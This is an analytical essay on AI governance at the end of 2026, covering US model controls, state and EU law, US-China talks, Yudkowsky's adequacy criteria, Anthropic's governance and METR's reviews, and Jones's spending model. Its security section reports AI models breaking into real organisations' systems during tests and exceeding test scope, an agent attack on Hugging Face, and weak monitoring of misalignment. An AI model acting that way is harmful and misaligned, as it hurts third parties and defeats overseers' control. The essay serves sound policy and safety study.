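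The American government restricts compute, but only China's. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent remotely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American developers to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions are currently meant to help the United States win the race, but some of the work behind them would be useful under Plan A, which also needs officials who know where chips are and who is using them.

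### American controls on new models

Donald Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

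Under the order, officials run classified tests of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers don't have to take part. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

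Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026) reports that while they were unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

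In October, Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The argument is plausible because every developer now knows that officials can take a model away from its users, even though no law obliges a developer to show them the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June, and so did the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The first think tank leans right and the second leans left, so the description is hard to dismiss as partisan.

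The administration reportedly finished the details of its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site.

These events weaken one reason for pessimism, the belief that no American government would restrict a leading American model. Officials did so within days, using powers they already had. But a halt or Plan A would require controlling training, and these measures only control who may use a model once it exists.

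They come closer to the aviation-style testing that Amodei proposed the same month, though the order covers only one of his four dangers, cyberattacks. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to rival companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy". A company that supports regulation might reasonably object to this kind of regulation.

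Trump has otherwise left safety mostly to the companies. In September he brought together top executives, who signed an agreement. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes it as mainly about self-regulation.

### State and European law

American states have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million if they don't follow the plan. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January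 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

California also requires the largest developers to summarize for the state the risks they find in using their own models internally. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release, but the law gives them no power to stop the developer from using it.

This is roughly the disclosure that Anthropic supported as a first step towards stricter rules. It falls far short of Plan A's research transparency, because developers write their own plans and can leave out trade secrets. Even so, the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* explains that the Commerce Department had until March 2026 to list the state laws it considered "onerous", and names California and Colorado as the most likely targets.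 Congress has not passed its own rules to replace the state laws.

The European Union's AI Act is stronger. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. As written, the Act includes most of what Amodei asked for in June.

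The Act is very permissive compared with a halt. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs a tenth of the size at which the Act's duties begin. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so, like Amodei's June proposal, it leaves a gap for in-house models.

In July 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Some will now apply from 2 December 2027 and the rest from 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The delay probably makes little difference to the risk of catastrophe, because these duties don't target the most capable models, but it shows how slowly law can move. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the last high-risk rules will take effect about five months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher.

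The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026. Legislators can evidently act faster when a harm is visible and hardly anybody defends it, which gives some support to the incremental approach. But a loss of control might not be visible until it was too late to legislate.

### International agreement

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing done "where appropriate". A company could therefore do no testing and say that none was appropriate. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

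The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Amodei had asked for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards, and the Paris Call is a start on that. But without Google and Meta, two of the biggest competitors, it does little to relieve the commercial pressure to race.

The United Nations has asked for more. In June its scientific panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Governments met in Geneva in July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, though GDN Online notes that they did not intend to produce a treaty. In his opening speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), Secretary-General António Guterres complained of an experiment on whole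 societies "without a plan and without consent".

By September the UN secretary-general was warning that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That warning is consistent with Plan A. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

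Guterres can't require anyone to do this. Four days before Guterres spoke in Barbados, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Without the United States, a framework would have little power over the leading developers.

Many smaller countries also want more AI. The Barbados summit's Call to Action on AI Safety mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed regional pools of chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Plan A, which offers data centres to countries that join, would suit these countries better than MIRI's treaty.

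### Talks between the United States and China

A halt and Plan A both depend on these two governments, and they have at least begun to talk. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that their delegations discussed keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups at a summit in Beijing in May. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026) because Trump prefers that name for AI in general, and the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence.

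The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the US and China would share methods of testing models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning, and they had not announced a date for the round of talks due in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

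Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it concerns how armies use AI and does nothing to slow its development. They should next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks they can make progress more easily on farm trade than on AI or chips.

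Even a good alert channel would be only as quick as the companies that supply the alerts. In the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI did not discover what its agents had done until days afterwards, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opens a lawsuit against the main American developers. And many incidents would fall outside the channel. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service, and Australia is not a party to it. (OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.)

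The Cold War offers a more hopeful comparison. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, so a modest channel can come before a real agreement. But the same nine-year gap starting now would end in 2035, and in the AI Futures Project's scenario an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence about four years before that.

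The talks also bear on Plan A's claims about who would want a deal. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump spoke against global rules. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. These statements fit Kokotajlo's view that the country behind has more reason to want an agreement, but they are weak evidence, because calling for coordination commits Xi to very little and he has not publicly offered to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres. On the American side, Plan A assumes a government that wants a slowdown, and the present one does not.

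### Public opinion and the lawsuit

Americans seem more worried about AI than their government is. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slow. Majorities of both parties said too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data cites that result in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), which compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them.

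These majorities are large, but the questions are easy to agree with. People may think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs, and "somewhat concerned" can describe a worry that would never change anyone's vote. Political will means being ready to accept sacrifices, such as slower economic growth or a smaller lead over China, and neither question mentions any. The polls suggest that voters would listen to a politician who proposed a slowdown, but they are much weaker evidence that voters would keep supporting it once they had to make those sacrifices.

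A 32-country Ipsos survey in 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. These regional differences would make it harder to win support for a worldwide treaty than for an American law.

Politics in Washington may be shifting toward regulating AI. Democrats won back control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Trump has said he is open to more guardrails, although he could veto a bill he disliked.

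On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking a court order to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models. The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits want the court to treat as unlawful include having AI improve itself and trying to build superintelligence.

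The nonprofits use the executives' own warnings as evidence, and object to the companies treating the development of unsafe products as "inevitable". Amodei made a version of the inevitability argument in January, but pointing to his competitors may do him little good in court. Company lawyers could also advise executives to stop talking publicly about the risks, which would be an unwelcome side effect.

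This is the only measure so far that aims at something like a halt. If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, five of the leading developers would have to stop, which is more than any government has attempted. But the injunction would not cover Chinese developers, and it would not provide inspectors, a treaty or a plan for using the time. Yudkowsky's objection to partial shutdowns would therefore apply. Even so, an injunction could force Congress to decide what the rules should be. No court has ruled on the case yet.

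### Existing measures and the three proposals

The incremental column mostly follows Amodei's proposals, since Narayanan and Kapoor would ask for fewer controls on the models themselves.

| Measure | A halt | Plan A | Incremental approach | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training more capable models | Ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Pause of about a year, then a capability ceiling that rises in steps | Training continues, with required tests | No limit |
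| Using AI to improve AI | Ban or close supervision | No intelligence explosion, with slower progress whenever safety requires it | Legal speed limits | No limit |
| Releasing a model | New models only within the training limits | Release below the ceiling | Independent tests, with power to block a release for four dangers | Voluntary and partly secret US system, backed by export controls; EU power to restrict or withdraw models |
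| Disclosure by developers | Declared training runs and joint inspections | Publication of nearly all research | Published safety plans and incident reports | Safety plans and incident reports in California; testing and incident reports in the EU |
| Control of chips | Monitored sites for every cluster above 16 H100s | Worldwide inventory, then licensed data centres with foreign inspectors | Export controls on rivals | US export controls on China, and no inventory |
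| US-China agreement | Treaty with joint approval of mid-sized training runs | Verified slowdown | Agreements as far as each side can verify them | A dialogue, a planned alert channel and an understanding on military decisions |
| Wider agreement | Coalition of as many countries as possible | Consortium that shares data centres and wealth | Common safety standards among democracies | The Paris Call, and a UN request for a framework within a year |
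| Enforcement between countries | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort | Each side able to destroy the other's data centres | No agreed mechanism | None |

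## What a careful AI developer would look like, and how today's developers compare

Governments leave most decisions about how to build AI to the companies that build it, so a lot depends on how careful those companies are. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) describes what he thinks a good AGI project would need. He had often complained that there was no project a well-meaning researcher could join, and he wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who asked what a good one would require. MIRI published it almost unchanged in May 2022. It sets a standard for a single organisation in a world with no treaty, so some of its requirements are very different from Plan A's.

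### The six dimensions

Trustworthy command means that reliable people control the project and its AI, both legally and in practice. Research closure is the ability to keep discoveries secret, whereas most research groups publish by default. Strong operational security stops spies from stealing the code, or enough information to rebuild it within about a year.

A good project is also credibly committed to the common good, both for people alive today and in the long run. It has an alignment mindset, which means that everyone involved expects alignment to be extremely hard and that somebody with real authority can invent new ways to achieve it. It needs enough money, talent, computing power and unpublished ideas to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals.

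Yudkowsky grades each dimension by level, though he says he tends to see projects as simply adequate or not. For operational security, the lowest level is "token", which means that strangers can't wander through the building. At "improving", an amateur can't steal the project's secrets, because staff encrypt them and sign confidentiality agreements. At "adequate", a major government would need to make an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed. Everyone on the project has passed checks like those for a government security clearance, and the AI runs in a guarded room with no connection to outside networks. "Excellent" means military-grade security. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone should seek it, because he wouldn't trust the kind of organisation that could provide it.

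The levels for the other five are roughly these:

| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in power opposes the very idea of alignment | A contract gives control of the technology to researchers who understand alignment, not to the board | The whole board understands the danger and would let technical leaders erase the AI to stop its release | No outside authority is likely to undo the safety measures |
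| Research closure | Staff can avoid publishing dangerous ideas, at some cost to themselves | A closed group keeps such ideas secret with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with secrecy and learns only what they need to know | None given |
| Common good | Leaders don't praise dictatorship, and talk vaguely about sharing the benefits | Leaders openly favour a good future for everyone and would release a cancer cure if they had one | Leaders aim for what humanity would want on reflection, and put avoiding harm before their own bright ideas | None given |
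| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that AIs won't automatically obey | The safety team does useful work, and leaders expect alignment to take extra effort | The project treats building AGI as mostly an alignment problem, under a technical lead with almost unlimited influence | None given |
| Resources | Enough to attract more money and talent | Able to do an unusual task a year before the rest of the field | A two-year lead | One project that good people join and rivals see no point in competing with |

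He adds an "unrealistic" level for resources, which is a single worldwide project with far more computing power than anyone else and at least ten extra years for alignment. He imagines that more competent civilisations run such a project, but warns people on Earth not to try it because the wrong people would end up in charge.

Yudkowsky made these demands because he expected that the first project to build AGI would need at least a year before it could safely use the AI for one limited job, stopping anyone else from destroying the world. During that year, anybody with a copy of the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and kill everyone. If several governments stole it, each would fear the others, and at least one would probably misjudge the danger. Even a leak of the main ideas might let a rival build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour.

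### What readers disputed

The longest argument in the comments was about that limited job. One reader said that it amounted to taking over the world with AI and deciding afterwards how to use the power, and that this would be highly unstable. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that somebody had to stop the dangerous projects, and that trying to give the first AGI humanity's final goals would be much riskier. Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide law to stop those projects. With such a law, a careful developer wouldn't need a lead over its rivals or the power to halt them, but it would still need good leaders, tight security and people who understood alignment.

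Another reader objected that the secrecy can lead to groupthink and leaves fewer people who might notice that a project is about to do something stupid. Somebody else pointed out that secrecy doesn't stop researchers from leaving and using what they have learned at a rival. This is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

A reader also objected to Yudkowsky's guess that the US National Security Agency already had the resources for the "improving" level. The reader thought that the agency was good at tasks where anyone can recognise success, such as breaking into a router, but that a researcher who was getting nowhere with AI could bluff its leaders "all damn day".

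Yudkowsky admits that alignment mindset has a similar problem, in that people who lack it can't tell who has it. In 2017 he thought a new project would more or less have to trust him or Soares, and perhaps Christiano. That may have been an honest assessment, but outsiders can't do much with a standard that only a few people can apply.

### Secrecy or openness

Plan A's research transparency is nearly the opposite of research closure. Both would keep a model's weights secret, so they conflict over methods and ideas.

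Yudkowsky assumed that rivals would be free to use anything that leaked. Plan A assumes that inspectors control nearly all the large computers, so anyone who reads about a dangerous method has nowhere to run it. Plan A is more concerned with mistakes that a developer hides or fails to notice. Until governments control the chips, Yudkowsky's assumption seems closer to the truth. Even chip controls might not remove the need for secrecy, since MIRI's draft treaty includes them and would still keep dangerous research secret.

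Anthropic already faces this choice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing that evidence was right by Yudkowsky's standard but wrong by Plan A's.

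The cuts also left readers dependent on other people's summaries. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one.

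### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public is a good test case for who controls an AI developer. Fortune describes the structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

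Investors who want faster growth therefore can't vote out a safety measure. This protection matters now that the company has public shareholders, and it probably puts Anthropic above Yudkowsky's "token" level. But the same structure makes it hard to overrule the founders if they are reckless. The trust could overrule them through the board, although its power can be amended.

The "adequate" level depends on what the directors believe and would do. Yudkowsky wants a board that wouldn't object if the technical leaders were ready to erase the AI to prevent its release. Outsiders can't learn this from filings and are unlikely to find out before a crisis. Anthropic also doesn't reach "excellent". In June the American government made it withdraw two models within days, and a government with that much power could presumably also press the company to drop a safeguard.

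Other developers may have less protection. If Yudkowsky is right that Google would replace Hassabis for trying to close Google DeepMind, then Hassabis doesn't have final command of the project he runs.

### Security against thieves and against the models

In 2017, Yudkowsky mostly had human thieves in mind. Today's developers also have to stop their own models from getting into places they shouldn't.

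In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed this summer, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test was set up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. Staff found the other, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

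Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In both cases, the testers had turned off the safeguards that normally limit hacking.

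Anthropic has reported lapses inside the company too. The lapses Mowshowitz picks out in *Anthropic Risk Report* include a case of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

This does not prove that a thief could take Anthropic's models, but a project that runs its AI in a sealed room would not connect it to the open internet by accident or take seven months to notice a break-in. OpenAI took days to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which was more serious. Both companies fall short of "adequate" here. It is harder to say whether a foreign government has already stolen their models, because a competent theft would leave nothing for outsiders to see. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its failures, since nobody can compare its record with that of a company that discloses less.

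### Promises, costs and the lead over rivals

There is plenty of evidence about developers' commitment to the common good, but it is hard to weigh. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety. Calvin listed nine things that he thought didn't fit Anthropic's warnings. They included $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped a promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Calvin also criticised a second, weaker framework that puts no binding limits on how the company uses models internally.

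Amodei answered by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money: delaying Mythos, blocking many biology questions, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He acknowledged some mistakes but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a careful company does far more to raise industry standards if it is among the leaders.

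Those sacrifices are better evidence than a mission statement, and they seem enough for Yudkowsky's "improving" level. Dropping the promise to stop counts against a higher rating. Amodei has since written that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, but the company would make that judgment itself.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that every leading company underinvests in safety because falling behind would do it too much damage. He blames competition rather than bad intentions, and thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face.

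A large lead would relieve some of that pressure, which is why Yudkowsky counts resources as a safety requirement. No developer seems to have one. A critic of Plan A estimated that the United States is about eight months ahead of China. If that is right, no developer can be two years ahead of everyone else.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight developers for its AI Safety Index of December 2025, and the grades were low. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute is not neutral about AI, and these grades are a year old, but the low marks for planning fit the later evidence from METR.

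### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. For example, it claims that a severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does was "very unlikely". It also lists ways the argument could be wrong. The models might have hidden abilities, recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, or change suddenly as they get bigger.

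*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low in July. METR based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do much worse, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

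That reason for a low estimate is worrying because it stops applying as models improve, and Anthropic has released newer models since July. The review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, although it did neither.

METR reached a similar verdict on the danger of AI taking over AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on this danger in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. By November, with much more access, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The threshold is of little use as a warning if Anthropic and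 its evaluators can't agree on whether it has been crossed.

Some employees are more worried than these reviews suggest. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe.

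Outsiders can't check how many employees think this, or how good their reasons are. But if the report is right, the companies may be entering the period Yudkowsky described, when a project has an AI it can't yet use safely and has to keep everyone else from getting it. His "adequate" project would have prepared for this, whereas the employees are reportedly still debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

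### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies respond to such doubts mainly by giving outsiders access, but until this autumn the outsiders saw fairly little. For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied largely on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests and answers to a questionnaire. METR could use the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

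EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say when a redaction mattered to its findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish.

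OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Before Anthropic announced its terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that no such arrangement could work. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Some of its staff have close social ties to people at the companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to decline the audit. Anthropic can also ask METR to leave, whereas the bank supervisors to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators work for a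 government that can punish the bank.

The October terms answer part of this. Evaluators who can publish without permission, and who can say that the company has hidden something important, are a real check on what it tells the public. METR's reviews have also been too critical to look like favours. Benton is about to join METR from Anthropic, which will give it expertise it could hardly get elsewhere but will also strengthen the ties Gyges objects to. The point about authority still stands, because METR could publish a conclusion that a model was too dangerous to keep running but couldn't make anyone switch it off.

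### What other engineers have to show first

Engineers in some other fields have to demonstrate safety before anyone depends on their work. They begin by specifying what each part must do in every condition that matters. A sensor on a space probe, for instance, has to report measurements at a specified rate and accuracy across a specified range of temperatures. The engineers need to understand the design well enough to predict its behaviour, and they compare their predictions with the results of many kinds of tests. If a part passes a test but doesn't behave as predicted, they have found something they don't understand.

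Regulators then require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. Before starting a reactor, the owner of a nuclear plant has to show regulators how the plant would cope with a list of possible accidents.

One objection is that nobody can write such a specification for advanced AI. Suppose a company asked an AI to found a business and run it for ten years. Much of the AI's value would come from decisions that nobody had thought of and so could not have listed in advance. Developers do write long documents about how their models should behave, and these get longer as the models become more capable. The documents work reasonably well as instructions, but developers don't understand their models well enough to show that they will comply, as engineers can for the systems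 they specify.

Developers don't know how to guarantee that an AI will never do certain things, such as break the law, though a short specification listing only those prohibitions might be enough. Models that behave well in ordinary use still go wrong when somebody sets out to trick them, just as a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry track may fail in freezing rain. Making AI very reliable at narrow tasks would help, but developers still wouldn't know how an AI would behave once it had far more power than it had in the tests.

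Some people conclude that the comparison is unfair and that AI needs its own standards, which to some extent it does. Doctors use drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials on enough patients can show that the drugs are reasonably safe. But a drug trial can go wrong without harming anyone outside it, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that the same is true of AI. If they are right, the lack of a specification is a reason to wait, just as it would be for a new kind of reactor.

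Yudkowsky's "adequate" level for alignment mindset includes a modest version of the engineers' method, in which the project writes down the assumptions its safety depends on and keeps checking whether they are true. Anthropic's risk report makes a start on writing them down, with numbered claims and a list of possible errors. The company is much further behind on checking them, since METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

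## How much money and delay the risk would justify

Testing an AI until there is good reason to trust it takes money and time. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much of each would be reasonable. Their answers range from spending nothing to spending a large part of everyone's income, and from launching superintelligence at once to waiting for decades. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

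### The value of removing a 1% risk

When American government agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value a life at about $10 million. This figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI. Removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than America's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000, but people would only have to pay it once. Spread over ten years, it comes to $10,000 a year, or about 12% of GDP per person. Over the same period, a risk of 0.1% would justify $1,000 a year at most. A risk of 10% would justify $100,000 a year, more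 than the average person produces, so this simple method breaks down for large risks.

These sums are the most it would make sense to pay to remove the whole risk, so the amount worth paying depends heavily on how well the spending works. If the money removed only a tenth of a 1% risk, it would be worth paying only $1,000 a year.

Jones got the idea from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. He thinks a danger from AI at least that large could justify a similar effort. He grants that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed 4% was the right amount. People also had good reason to think that staying apart would slow a virus, while nobody knows what would make a superintelligence safe.

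### Jones's formula and results

Jones works out the best share of income to spend, *s*, from this formula:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of average consumption, which is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product of the three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, and the best share to spend is slightly less than that.

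Extra spending becomes less effective as the total grows, because people try the most promising ideas first, and Jones's full model allows for this. It assumes a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The model ignores future generations and any wealth that AI might bring. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he varied the assumptions at random 10 million times, the average was 8.1%. About two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1%, and a third gave zero.

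But 15.8% can't be the right amount for a 1% risk. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and, in the model, lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. Counting the whole cost has exactly the same effect on the answer as making the risk ten times smaller, so each of these results applies to a risk ten times larger than the one Jones gives. The table corrects several of them in this way.

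| Risk before spending | Change to Jones's main assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0 | 1% |
| 5% | None | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| 10% | None | 15.8% | 6.7% |
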